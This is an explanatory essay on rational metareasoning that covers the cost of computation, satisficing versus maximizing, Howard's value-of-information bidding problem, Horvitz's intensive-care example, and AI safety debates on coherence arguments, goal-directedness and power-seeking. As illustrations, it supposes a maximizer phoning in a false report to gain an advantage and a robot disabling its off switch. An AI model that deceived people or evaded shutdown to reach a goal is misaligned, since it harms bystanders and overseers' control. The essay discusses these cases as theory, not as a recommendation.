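# Rational metareasoning and the cost of computation: why an agent that prices its own thinking still maximizes

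## Maximizing, satisficing and the cost of computation

Rational metareasoning studies how an agent should decide what to think about, and for how long, before it acts. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a chess program. The field grew out of decision theory, the mathematical account of choice under uncertainty. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) traces its beginnings to the 1960s, when Ronald Howard worked out what a piece of information is worth to a decision maker, and James Matheson and I. J. Good separately applied the same reasoning to the decision maker's own calculations. Researchers in artificial intelligence developed the idea further in the 1980s, since most of their programs faced problems too large to solve exactly. All of this work holds that an agent should weigh the benefit of a good decision against the effort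 of reaching it.

### Expected utility and the maximizer

Suppose a traveler wants to reach a friend's dinner in a distant town. She has many possible itineraries and only a printed timetable to help her choose. She cares about arriving on time. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers, such as 100 for arriving on time and 40 for arriving late.

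She can choose only an itinerary, and because trains run late, she can't be sure of its outcome. So she needs a number for each itinerary. The standard one is its expected utility, which is the average of the numbers given to its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the coast route has an 80 percent chance of getting her there on time, its expected utility is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40, or 88. An inland route with a 50 percent chance of arriving on time has an expected utility of 70.

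John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that utilities can be derived from a person's preferences among gambles, without introspection, if those preferences meet three conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* sets them out. First, the person can rank any two gambles, and the rankings never run in a circle. Second, however good or bad an outcome is, some mixture of probabilities can balance it. Third, mixing the same additional gamble into two others never reverses the preference between them. Anyone who meets these conditions ranks gambles as if by expected utility, whether or not they do any arithmetic.

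A maximizer is an agent that takes the option it ranks highest by a fixed utility function. If it ranks the coast above the inland route, it takes the coast. A maximizer need not be greedy, because its utility function can be about anything, including the friend's feelings.

### Why no agent examines every option

With six trains at each of four stations, the traveler has 1,296 possible itineraries. Calculating the expected utility of them all, at one minute each, would take more than 21 hours, and the dinner would be over by then.

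Classical decision theory makes no allowance for the cost of computation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon listed what the theory requires of a chooser: a definite payoff for every possible outcome, a consistent ranking of all the payoffs, and either certainty about what each action leads to or a definite probability for each result. He saw no evidence that people perform these computations in any situation of real complexity. In chess, for example, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Simon tried a procedure that looked only for clearly winning lines, and in each of two positions it left fewer than 100 variations to examine. Two positions give only a very rough estimate, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters.

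The problem arises even when nothing about the world is uncertain. The statistician Leonard Savage imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit is fixed, so a person who fully followed the theory would have to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In 1967 Savage asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would end in paradox but admitted that he could not prove it. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) similarly objected to perfect rationality as the standard for an intelligent system because nothing can meet its requirements, and they blamed it for a wide gap between theory and practice in artificial intelligence.

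People get by with methods that give up some quality to save a great deal of effort. Griffiths (2020) gives the example of the Rubik's cube in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*. Any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but finding the shortest solutions took a great deal of computation, and they are stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit into a short booklet.

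### A threshold, or a price on thinking

Simon responded by changing what counts as a successful choice. A satisficer accepts any option that meets a set threshold. If the traveler sets hers at an expected utility of 85, she considers itineraries in the order she comes across them and takes the first that reaches it, such as the coast route at 88. She doesn't check whether any of the other 1,200 or so is better, and she doesn't need to estimate how much time or effort checking would take. Simon called the threshold the aspiration level, a term from psychology, and allowed it to change. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a traveler who finds nothing that reaches 85 eventually settles for 80.

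Other theorists kept maximization but counted the cost of making the decision. Good had already remarked in 1952 that the rules of rational behavior take time and effort to apply. In 1961 the economist George Stigler modeled the buyer of a second-hand car as searching until the cost of further search equals its marginal return. Simon objected that the buyer must then estimate costs and returns in a situation already too complicated for him, but he conceded in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), that he had derived the same formal result himself. Among economists, balancing decision quality against decision cost became a popular reading of "bounded rationality", Simon's phrase for the condition of agents with limited knowledge and computing power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such agents are utility maximizers on this reading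 once their constraints are specified.

An agent that accounts for the cost of thinking makes decisions at two levels. At the object level it chooses an action in the world, and at the metalevel it chooses which computations to run before acting. For a traveler, which train to board is an object-level question, and whether to work out one more itinerary first is a metalevel question. Griffiths describes reasoning as solving a problem and metareasoning as solving the problem of how to solve it.

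She might also phone the station to ask whether the coast line is running. The call would tell her something new about the world, and its worth is the value of information, which is the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding now. Working out an itinerary tells her nothing new about the world, because she already has every departure time, but it may still improve her decision. The value of computation is the expected improvement in a decision from running a computation, minus the cost of running it.

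### The combined utility

Put the benefit and the expense into one quantity and the result is the combined utility, the utility of the outcome minus the cost of the computation used to reach it:

combined utility = U(outcome) − c × n

U(outcome) is the utility of the final outcome, which for the traveler is 100 if she arrives on time and 40 if she arrives late. n is the number of computations the agent ran before it acted, here the number of itineraries she worked out. c is the compute price, the utility subtracted for each computation. With c at 1, a traveler who works out five itineraries and arrives on time ends with 95, and one who works out two and arrives late ends with 38. Every itinerary she works out counts toward n, including those that turn out to be useless.

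The formula has several versions. Hay and colleagues call the quantity "net utility" and assign the same cost c to every computation, which they acknowledge is a simplification. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the goal of metareasoning as maximizing the rewards of the resulting decisions minus the costs of the computations. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, lets the cost vary between computations and writes the formula as a loss to minimize. He limits it to cases where computations matter only through the final decision and the resources they consume. The traveler meets this condition if she plans at home, but not if she plans on a moving train, because the train passes junctions while she reads.

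Using c assumes that effort and outcomes share a single scale, because c is how much of the outcome the agent would give up to save one computation. This is a substantial assumption, and Tuisov states it as a condition. Simon thought that people generally could not meet it, since they do not know the cost of their search and have no set of weights for comparing different kinds of payoff. The assumption is easier to grant for a computer program, because a programmer can simply set the value of c.

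An agent cannot know the outcome in advance, so it uses the expected value of the combined utility, which gives it a stopping rule. Suppose the traveler has found the coast route, worth 88. She believes that one in ten of the itineraries she has not yet examined would give her a 95 percent chance of arriving on time, which is worth 97, and that the rest are no better than the coast. The expected improvement from working out one more is a tenth of 9 points, or 0.9. If the computation costs 1, its value is −0.1 and she should stop, but if it costs 0.5, its value is +0.4 and she should work out another itinerary.

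The 9 points in this sum are the stakes, meaning the difference in utility between the better options and the worse ones. When an agent stops depends on both the stakes and the cost of computation, and a difference in either can look to an observer like a difference in patience. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) applies the stopping rule to people and to language models that generate reasoning before they answer. A person and a model might expect the same gain in accuracy from one more step but value that gain differently, so an explanation of why one of them stops has to include its goals and the cost of a step, as well as how much the step would help.

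Without a cost of computation, the traveler has no reason to stop computing, at least by this reckoning. Tuisov gives a short proof that one more computation never lowers the expected quality of the final choice, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly, which is a strong assumption for a tired person. The traveler therefore stops either because of the cost or because she has a compute budget, a fixed upper limit on computation that applies however much utility she could gain by continuing. If the ticket office closes in ten minutes and each itinerary takes a minute to evaluate, she can evaluate only ten, however promising the eleventh looks.

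### Stopping early and being mild

AI safety researchers have a separate reason to want agents that stop. Mild optimization is pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without pressure towards extreme solutions. The entry *soft optimizer* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink, does so, and stops. Part of the motive is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people wanted from it once someone optimizes it hard. plex and TurnTrout (2020), two pseudonymous contributors to the forum LessWrong, describe mild optimization as an approach to mitigating this problem.

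The traveler's utility function illustrates this pressure because it counts only whether she is on time. She could raise her chances to 99 percent by phoning in a false report of a tree on the line, so that the connecting train waits for hers. That option has a utility of 99.4, higher than any honest itinerary. A maximizer that considered it would take it, unless the utility function also counted the passengers on the connecting train. A mild agent would have no incentive to do so, because it would already have found a good way to get to dinner.

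Proposals for building mild agents need two more terms. A base distribution is a reference pattern of behavior that is trusted to be acceptable. An agent draws its choices from this distribution or compares them with it. For the traveler, it could be the way ordinary passengers make the journey, since very few of them report trees that don't exist. An agent is reflectively stable if it prefers to keep its own way of deciding, both in itself and in anything it builds. A plain satisficer is not reflectively stable, as the Alignment Forum entry notes. The traveler with a threshold of 85 could hand the whole trip to an assistant who maximizes, since the assistant's plan will probably meet the threshold too.

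A compute price makes an agent think less, but it does not make the agent mild. The agent stops searching when the next improvement is worth less than the computation needed to find it, so the first thing it gives up is the search for the last fraction of a percent. At a price of 1, the traveler boards the coast train and never gets as far as thinking about trees. Her behavior that evening looks the same as that of a satisficer with a threshold of 85.

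The answer has to come from cases, which range from a company bidding for a contract to a language model that incurs a cost for every word of its reasoning. For each case, it is worth asking what the agent maximizes, what the cost of computation changes, and what it leaves unchanged.

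## Why any behavior maximizes some utility function

Every behavior maximizes some utility function, so an answer to the question of what an agent maximizes can be true but useless. The method for constructing such a function takes only a few lines to write down, and it works even for a robot that only twitches.

### The twitching robot

Suppose a robot with one arm runs for three seconds. Each second it jerks the arm left or right, following a list its builder stored in memory: left, right, right. It has no sensors and makes no plans.

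A history is a complete record of what happens from start to finish. Three jerks, each left or right, allow eight histories. One possible utility function assigns 1 to left-right-right and 0 to the other seven. The robot always produces left-right-right, so its expected utility is 1, the highest value the function can take. The robot therefore behaves exactly as a maximizer of this function would.

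A more complicated robot only requires a longer list of favored histories. If the robot jerks left when a lamp is on and right when the lamp is off, the utility function assigns 1 to every history in which the jerks match the lamp and 0 to the rest. If a coin inside the robot decides the direction, the histories also record the coin flips, and the function assigns 1 only to those in which the jerks match the flips.

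The utility has to depend on the whole history, though. Suppose it instead gave one point for each correct jerk, and the robot could spend its first second disabling its off switch so that it ran for ten seconds. The robot would lose one point and gain seven by doing this, so a robot that just followed its list would no longer be maximizing. If a single wrong jerk brings the total to 0, disabling the switch doesn't help.

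The same construction works for the traveler. One utility function assigns 1 to the evening if she boards the coast train, another if she phones in a false report of a fallen tree, and a third if she stays at home. Whatever she does, someone can describe her afterwards as having maximized a utility function.

### What coherence arguments leave open

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction to argue that coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. Coherence arguments hold that an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility, or else it will accept trades that are certain to leave it worse off. Some readers had concluded that any sufficiently capable AI would have goals and pursue them hard. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, summarizes his objection as follows: any behavior maximizes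 some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about observed behavior, noting that whatever history an agent produces, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other.

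The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not rule this out. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the theorem for any finite set of outcomes and gives complete histories as an example. Without uncertainty, its conditions on gambles do not apply, and the ranking only has to cover every outcome and contain no cycles. A ranking that puts one history first and ties all the others meets both requirements.

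Whether a behavior maximizes utility depends mostly on what counts as an outcome. Suppose a traveler holds a ticket for the coast route. She pays 5 to swap it for an inland ticket, 5 to swap that for a bus ticket, and 5 to swap the bus ticket for the coast ticket again. She now has the ticket she started with and is 15 poorer. If her utility depends only on the ticket and the money she ends up with, and more money is better, she has made a mistake. But if it depends on the whole evening, she may enjoy swapping tickets enough that the swaps maximize her utility.

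*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines whether we could predict the behavior of advanced AI from expected utility theory alone. According to Harris's summary of the paper, this requires three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what expected utility maximizers do. Bales rejects all three. The robot is enough to refute the third, since someone who knows only that it maximizes some utility function can't predict which way its arm will move next.

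Even much stronger assumptions about an agent can leave its behavior hard to predict. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility over final outcomes and asks what follows if we know nothing about its goals. Power helps with a very wide range of goals, so there is some truth in the idea that such an agent will tend to seek it. But Tarsney also proves that in many situations the agent's options can't be ranked by power, so the tendency predicts nothing in those cases. It predicts more when the agent has a good chance at absolute or near-absolute power.

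### Restricting utility to outcomes

The opposing argument starts from the ticket swaps. If utility depends on results and not on the route to them, some behavior is wasteful, and the coherence theorems apply to it. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that coherence arguments may weigh against behavior they do not rule out. She counts Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, among those who agree with Shah, and she disagrees with both.

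Levine suggests that competition may discourage circular behavior. An agent that pays to trade its way around a cycle ends up poorer than it began, so over time the survivors tend to look like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its actions with a numerical reward, has a similar effect. If the reward depends on results, training penalizes any system that runs in circles, so a preference for circular histories seems unlikely to survive.

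I find this persuasive as a claim about the AI systems people are likely to build.

The argument depends on facts about markets, builders and training methods, so it isn't a theorem. Shah objected only to the view that the mathematics was enough by itself. Restricting utility to results also excludes ordinary preferences. For example, a pianist who wants to play a piece all the way through cares about the history. A snapshot taken at the last note could look the same if she had played only that note and falsely remembered the rest.

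Even with outcomes restricted, some philosophers doubt that the theorems apply to every rational agent, because they question the condition that the agent can rank any two options. Suppose the traveler finds the coast and inland trips too different to compare, with or without a window seat on the coast train, though she prefers having the window seat to not having it. She might swap the coast trip with a window seat for the inland trip, then swap that for the coast trip without one, and end up worse off than she began. The usual remedy is to rank all her options, but she can also prevent the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. No utility function represents her preferences, because the inland trip would need the same utility as each coast trip, and the two coast trips have different utilities.

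*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that maximizing expected utility is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational agency, and that designers could build AI tools with locally coherent preferences that do not combine into a single utility function. Tarsney also doubts that optimization would eliminate every agent that fails to maximize expected utility.

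The designer of an agent that penalizes its own thinking chooses both the utility function and the size of the penalty. The agent therefore maximizes a known quantity, whether or not rational agents in general must maximize utility.

### Naming the utility and the price first

Even a robot that only twitches maximizes some utility function. The claim that a satisficer, or another agent meant to be mild, is really a maximizer is therefore empty unless the critic names the utility function and the cost of computation before seeing the behavior, because only then could the behavior prove the critic wrong.

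The traveler already has the coast route, and combined utility deducts 0.5 for each itinerary she works out. As before, it predicts that she will work out one more, and she does. A history-based utility function that assigns 1 to what she did that evening and 0 to everything else fits her behavior equally well so far.

If the timetable is printed in smaller type, checking each itinerary takes twice the effort and subtracts 1 from her combined utility. Combined utility now predicts that she will stop, because the expected gain from another itinerary is only 0.9. The history-based function makes no prediction. One version of it gives 1 to stopping when the type is small, another gives 1 to carrying on, and both fit the first evening equally well. We can only choose between them after seeing what she does. If she carries on, the combined-utility account was wrong about something, while the history-based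 account can simply give 1 to that history too. A satisficer with a threshold of 85 would stop at 88 in either type size. Psychologists have tested predictions of this sort in experiments on people.

Specifying the utility and the price doesn't specify the traveler's beliefs. If she keeps reading when the type is small, she may care more about punctuality than the critic assumed, or she may think that more than one in ten itineraries are better. Levine notes that behavior alone can't distinguish between such explanations, even in principle, because many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behavior.

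But fixing the goal helps a great deal. Levine describes an agent that chooses between two treatments when a hidden factor decides which one works. An experimenter varies the probability of that factor and notes when the agent switches treatments. Suppose that only cures count, that the first treatment can work only when the factor is present and the second only when it is absent, and that the agent switches to the first when the probability reaches 25 percent. The agent must then rate the two equally, so it is acting as if the first treatment, where it can work, cures three times as often as the second does. Richens and Everitt turned this idea into a theorem, which takes the utility function as given and shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that does well across enough such changes reveals an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

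### Grading how strongly behavior aims at a goal

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how strongly an agent's behavior is directed at a given utility function, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior.

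In their example, a mouse is in the middle of a corridor, and a piece of cheese is to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and then moves one way. The utility function is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The mouse moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time.

The calculation begins with a family of model mice that pursue the cheese with varying competence. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behavior that achieves it, so that the model assumes nothing beyond that level of success. Here the family has a simple formula:

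P(toward the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

The number β measures how reliably the model mouse pursues the cheese. When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and when β is large, it goes for the cheese almost every time. If β is negative, the mouse avoids the cheese.

The β that best predicts the real mouse is ln 2, because then e^β is 2, e^−β is 0.5, and the predicted probability of going to the cheese is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, which matches how often the mouse does so. A prediction's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse actually did, here 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. A prediction that always gives each direction a probability of one half scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. The MEG is the difference between these scores, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options.

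The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

| How the mouse moves | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|
| Always toward the cheese | 0.69 |
| Toward the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 |
| By coin flip | 0 |
| Always left, wherever the cheese is | 0 |
| Away from the cheese 80 percent of the time | 0.19 |

The mouse that always goes left poses the same problem as the twitching robot. It gets the cheese half the time, no better than chance, and scores 0 for goal-directedness. But if the utility function depends on the mouse's own movement and gives +1 for left, the same mouse scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, given enough freedom in the choice of utility function, every deterministic way of behaving is maximally directed at its own actions. They therefore measure goal-directedness with respect to variables that exclude those actions, such as where the cheese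 ends up, and mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative. The reply to Shah takes a related view, that attributing a goal is justified when it gives a shorter prediction of behavior. A utility function that rewards the robot's exact twitches fails this test because it takes longer to describe than the twitches themselves.

In the last row of the table, a mouse that avoids cheese scores as well as one that seeks it. This is because the score measures how unlikely the result is to have happened by chance, and consistent failure is also unlikely to happen by chance. Multiplying the score by −1 for agents that do worse than chance would separate the two.

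MacDermott and colleagues also tested the measure in a small simulated grid, where an agent must reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushes it off course. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score fell toward 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the best possible behavior each time. The score fell again, even though the behavior was still optimal, because success at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. They warn that the calculation may be intractable in environments much larger than these grids. Two almost identical agents can also get very different scores if one early difference sends them to different parts of the grid.

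In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) sought a measure that takes less computation. They train a classifier to estimate how much more likely a given behavior is to come from solving a randomly chosen reward function than from choosing behavior at random. In 10,000 small random environments, the most useful clue was whether an agent stayed where it was, which goal-directed agents did less often. They also trained some copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on a signal from a single word fragment per text and others on every fragment. A classifier could tell the copies apart by their internal activity, even on a second set of math problems. This falls well short of detecting a goal, since the link between a sparse training signal and a sparse reward is only an analogy. The method also averages over many random rewards, so it can't show whether an agent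 is directed at one particular utility function.

Nobody has settled the matter since. In September 2026, Levine was still asking what increases along the scale from a thermostat to a chess engine to a person. As a stopgap, Levine proposed using the length of task that an AI system can complete about half the time, but this measures performance and does not define a goal.

### Why mildness is relative

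A low MEG does not show that an agent is mild. Suppose the mouse moves toward the cheese only 80 percent of the time because it takes one quick sniff and goes where the smell seems to come from. A second sniff would make it certain of the direction. The cheese is worth 1, one sniff reduces the mouse's utility by 0.2, and two reduce it by 0.5 in total. Its expected utility is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 with one sniff and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with two, so by sniffing once it maximizes the value of the cheese minus the penalty for sniffing. An observer who records only the cheese's location and the mouse's direction measures a MEG of 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. An observer who also records the smell and the choice not to sniff again, and who uses the combined utility, measures the maximum.

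An agent's behavior depends as much on the options it considers as on its utility function. Suppose one traveler has never thought of phoning in a false report, and another has thought of it but would never do it. Both board the coast train. Their behavior can distinguish them only in a situation where both see the call as an option.

Any measure of goal-directedness also needs a reference behavior. MEG uses a coin flip, so a mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time gets a positive score. If the reference is instead ordinary mice that also find it 80 percent of the time, that mouse scores 0 and a perfect one scores only 0.22. Similarly, if the reference is ordinary passengers, a traveler who works out a few itineraries and takes a good one differs little from it, while one who stops a train with a lie differs a lot. This is true however well a utility function written afterward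 fits either traveler's behavior.

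## Howard's bidding problem and the value of information

In 1966 Ronald Howard, who taught engineering at Stanford, published a small bidding problem that shows how to put a price on information. Howard stated the company's goal and the probabilities before the company acted, so there is no room to invent a utility function after the fact. *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson 1984) reprints the paper with two sequels from 1967 and 1968.

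Howard was reacting to Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures the information in a message only by how improbable its content was. Suppose a person is as likely to lose everything in the stock market as to have whale steak for supper. By Shannon's measure, news of either event is equally informative. Howard wanted a measure that also took account of what the event would cost the person.

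### Bidding blind

A company is bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. It doesn't know what the work will cost or what its rivals' lowest bid will be, and it wants the highest expected profit. Howard assumed that the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2, in units such as millions of dollars. He also assumed that the cost and the rival bid are independent of each other and of the company's own bid.

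Call the company's bid b. The company wins if the lowest rival bid is above b, which has probability 1 − b/2. If it wins, it collects b and pays a cost that averages 1/2. So:

expected profit = (1 − b/2) × (b − 1/2)

The expected profit is zero at a bid of 1/2, where the company often wins but breaks even on average, and zero again at 2, where it never wins. Between those bids the curve is a symmetrical arch, so it peaks halfway, at 5/4. A company that bids 5/4 wins with probability 3/8 and earns 3/4 on average when it does, so its expected profit is 9/32, or 27/96. In dollars, it bids $1.25 million and expects to make $281,250.

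### What a clairvoyant is worth

Howard then imagined a perfect clairvoyant who offers to reveal one or both of the unknown amounts before the company bids. The clairvoyant's help is worth the expected profit with it minus the expected profit without it.

Suppose the clairvoyant reveals the cost, p. The expected profit becomes (1 − b/2) × (b − p), which is zero at bids of p and 2, so the best bid is again halfway between them, at 1 + p/2. The expected profit is then (1 − p/2)²/2. The company must decide whether to hire the clairvoyant before hearing p, so it averages this profit over costs from 0 to 1 and gets 28/96. Knowing the cost is therefore worth 1/96, or about $10,400.

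Now suppose the clairvoyant instead reveals the lowest rival bid, r. The company can win by bidding just under r, which gives an expected profit of r − 1/2, so it should bid only if r is above 1/2. Averaged over all rival bids, counting zero profit when the company stays out, the expected profit is 54/96, twice the expected profit without the clairvoyant.

If the company learns both amounts, it bids just under r whenever r is more than p, and stays out otherwise.

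| What the company learns | Its best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5/4 | 27/96 | none |
| Its own cost, p | 1 + p/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid, r | Just under r, if r is above 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | Just under r, if r is above p | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The rival bid has a range only twice as wide as the cost, but knowing it is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard explained that the company can do far more with knowledge of the rival bid, because it then controls whether it wins the contract. Both figures assume perfect information, so they are upper limits on what real advice is worth. The company should therefore pay accountants considerably less than $10,400 to study its costs.

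Knowing both the cost and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the 28/96 total of their separate values. A company that knows only the rival bid makes two kinds of mistake. When the rival bid is between 1/2 and 1, it takes the contract even if the work will cost more than it is paid. When the rival bid is below 1/2, it stays out even if the work would cost less than that bid. Each kind of mistake loses 1/96 on average, and knowing the cost prevents both. Knowing the cost is therefore worth 2/96 to a company that already knows the rival bid, compared with 1/96 to one that knows nothing else. Valuing pieces of information one at a time can miss this difference, though Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later accepted a similar simplification in a program that played the board game Othello.

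### Free information never hurts on average

None of the values in the table is negative, and for an ideal agent none could be. I. J. Good published a proof in 1967, and Tuisov's proof about computations follows the same reasoning. Let a₀ be the action the agent would choose with no further information, and let x be whatever it might learn. After learning x, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility given x. That action is at least as good as a₀, because a₀ is still available. This holds for every x, so it holds on average:

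average over x of [highest E(U | action, x)] ≥ average over x of E(U | a₀, x) = E(U | a₀)

E(U | a₀) is the expected utility of a₀, and E(U | a₀, x) is its expected utility after the agent learns x. The last step holds because the agent's current beliefs are the probability-weighted average of the beliefs it might have after learning x.

The guarantee covers only the average profit. Howard calculated in his 1967 paper that knowing the cost raises the company's profit with probability 6/32, makes no difference with probability 19/32, and lowers the profit with probability 7/32. The profit falls, for example, if the company learns that its cost is 0.2, lowers its bid from 1.25 to 1.1, and the lowest rival bid is 1.5. It would have won with either bid, so it earns 0.15 less. In the same paper Howard corrected a remark in his earlier one, which had implied that a company that knows only its own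 cost can lose money. Such a company always bids at least its cost, so it cannot lose money. Only a company that knows the rival bid but not its own cost risks a loss, which happens with probability 1/16.

Good's proof also assumes that learning x changes only the agent's beliefs. If the rivals discover that the company has a spy, they may change their bids, and then the company could do worse than if it had never hired one. *The Endogenous Value of Information* (Weber, 2003) shows that when two or more agents interact, a more informative signal is not always more valuable. A seller of information may even earn more by garbling it.

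### A fee creates a stopping point

Suppose Howard's clairvoyant charges the same fee to reveal the rival bid as to reveal the company's own cost. At a fee below 2/96, the company buys both facts. Between 2/96 and 27/96, it buys only the rival bid, because also learning its own cost would add just 2/96 to its expected profit. Above 27/96, it buys nothing and bids 5/4. At a fee of 5/96, for example, its expected profit after fees is 49/96 if it buys only the rival bid, 46/96 if it buys both facts, and 27/96 if it buys neither.

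The fee determines how much the company knows when it bids, but not how it uses that information. Once the company knows the rival bid, it has already paid the fee, so it bids just under the rival whether the information cost $1 or $250,000.

### From facts to computations

Howard's clairvoyant reveals facts about the world. In 1968, in the last of the three papers, James Matheson used the same bidding problem to extend the method to calculations. He observed that people usually decide how much analysis to do by intuition and budget, and he proposed working it out from the value of the decision.

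This raises a difficulty, because a calculation may use only information the company already has, and a perfect reasoner would know its result in advance. Savage's remote digit of π is an example. Matheson's method treats the result of an analysis as an uncertain fact. Before commissioning the analysis, the company assigns a probability to each result it might produce. The average of those results, weighted by their probabilities, must match what the company believes now, so it can't expect the analysis to bring good news.

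In Matheson's example, a detailed study of the cost has two equally likely results. One would lower the expected cost from 1/2 to 1/3, and the other would raise it to 2/3. The company would then bid 7/6 or 4/3, and its expected profit, averaged over the two results, would be 0.2847, compared with 0.28125 without the study. The study is therefore worth 1/288, or about $3,500, a third of the value of knowing the cost exactly. If the study costs $5,000, the company should bid without it, even though the study would improve the bid. Matheson applied the same method to Monte Carlo analysis, which estimates a quantity by random sampling, and to numerical analysis.

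Also in 1968, Good applied decision theory to controlling search in chess programs, as Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman recount in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989). A chess program already has the rules and the position, so it can gain only the results of its own calculations. Suppose it gives its favored move a 60 percent chance of winning and an alternative 50 percent. A calculation that could raise the alternative to at most 58 percent has no value, however much it reveals about the position, because the program would still play the same move.

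Good used the term Type II rationality for decisions that take into account the resources reasoning uses. Type I rationality follows the axioms of decision theory regardless of how much reasoning that takes. A Type I chess player would find the best move but might lose on time, while a Type II player would settle for a slightly worse move to save time for later ones.

Type II rationality is still maximization, and the thing it maximizes is the combined utility.

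### Thinking while the patient waits

In the 1980s Eric Horvitz, then at Stanford, applied these ideas to intensive care, where the harm from slow reasoning is easy to see. In *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 2013), first presented in 1987, he separated two kinds of value. The object-related value is what a computed answer is worth for the medical decision itself. The inference-related value is what is lost in producing the answer, mainly through delay but also through a physician's inability to follow the reasoning. He called the combined utility the comprehensive value.

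His example is a system that monitors a patient with breathing trouble and decides whether to give a costly treatment. The longer it computes, the more precisely it knows the probability that the patient has the condition, but the patient gets worse in the meantime. Horvitz represented this by multiplying the value of the answer by a discount between 1 and 0, rather than subtracting a cost of thinking. The comprehensive value rises to a peak and then falls, and the system should act at the peak.

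The best way to compute also depends on how urgent the case is. Suppose a thorough simulation produces an answer worth 90 in three minutes, and a simplified model produces one worth 70 in one minute. If an answer keeps 85 percent of its value after three minutes and 95 percent after one, the simulation is better, at 76.5 to 66.5. If the patient is declining faster, and an answer keeps only 30 percent after three minutes and 70 percent after one, the simplified model is better, at 49 to 27. In an emergency, such as a sudden fall in blood pressure, an immediately available stored rule may be better than both. Horvitz argued this from sketched curves and had no test results at that point. He also noted that deciding how to compute itself takes computation, and proposed limiting that effort to avoid an endless regress.

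The 1989 paper made the method precise by defining the expected value of computation as the expected change in comprehensive value from computing for longer. When the cost is simply subtracted, this is the value of computation the traveler weighed before working out another itinerary.

The patient in this paper is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has difficulty breathing. She may be in respiratory failure or have something milder. If she is in failure and the staff don't put her on a ventilator, she is at high risk of cardiac arrest. If they ventilate her when she isn't in failure, she may be hard to wean off the ventilator and may catch pneumonia.

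Suppose the utilities are 80 for ventilating a patient in failure, 70 for ventilating one who isn't, 20 for leaving a patient in failure untreated, and 100 for leaving a patient who isn't in failure untreated. The two choices have equal expected utility when the probability of failure is 1/3. Above that probability, the system should recommend the ventilator.

The system gets the probability from a network of 37 linked medical variables, and an exact answer can take a long time. Horvitz and colleagues used a method that splits the problem into parts and solves the most informative parts first. As it works, its upper and lower bounds on the answer move closer together. One way of splitting the network produced 144 parts, which would have taken nearly half an hour to solve at about 12 seconds each on the computer they used.

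Suppose the bounds are currently 0.15 and 0.65, and the final answer is equally likely to be anywhere between them. The best estimate is 0.4, so a system that acts now recommends the ventilator, which would be a mistake if the final answer were below 1/3. Suppose also that delay steadily reduces the ventilator's utility for a patient in failure, from 80 to 50 over the full calculation. The gap between the bounds halves every 36 seconds, the rate that Horvitz and colleagues measured for a typical case.

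| Time spent computing before acting | Expected utility for the patient |
|---|---|
| None | 74.0 |
| 36 seconds | 74.4 |
| 72 seconds | 75.4 |
| 144 seconds | 75.9 |
| The full calculation, about 29 minutes | 69.4 |

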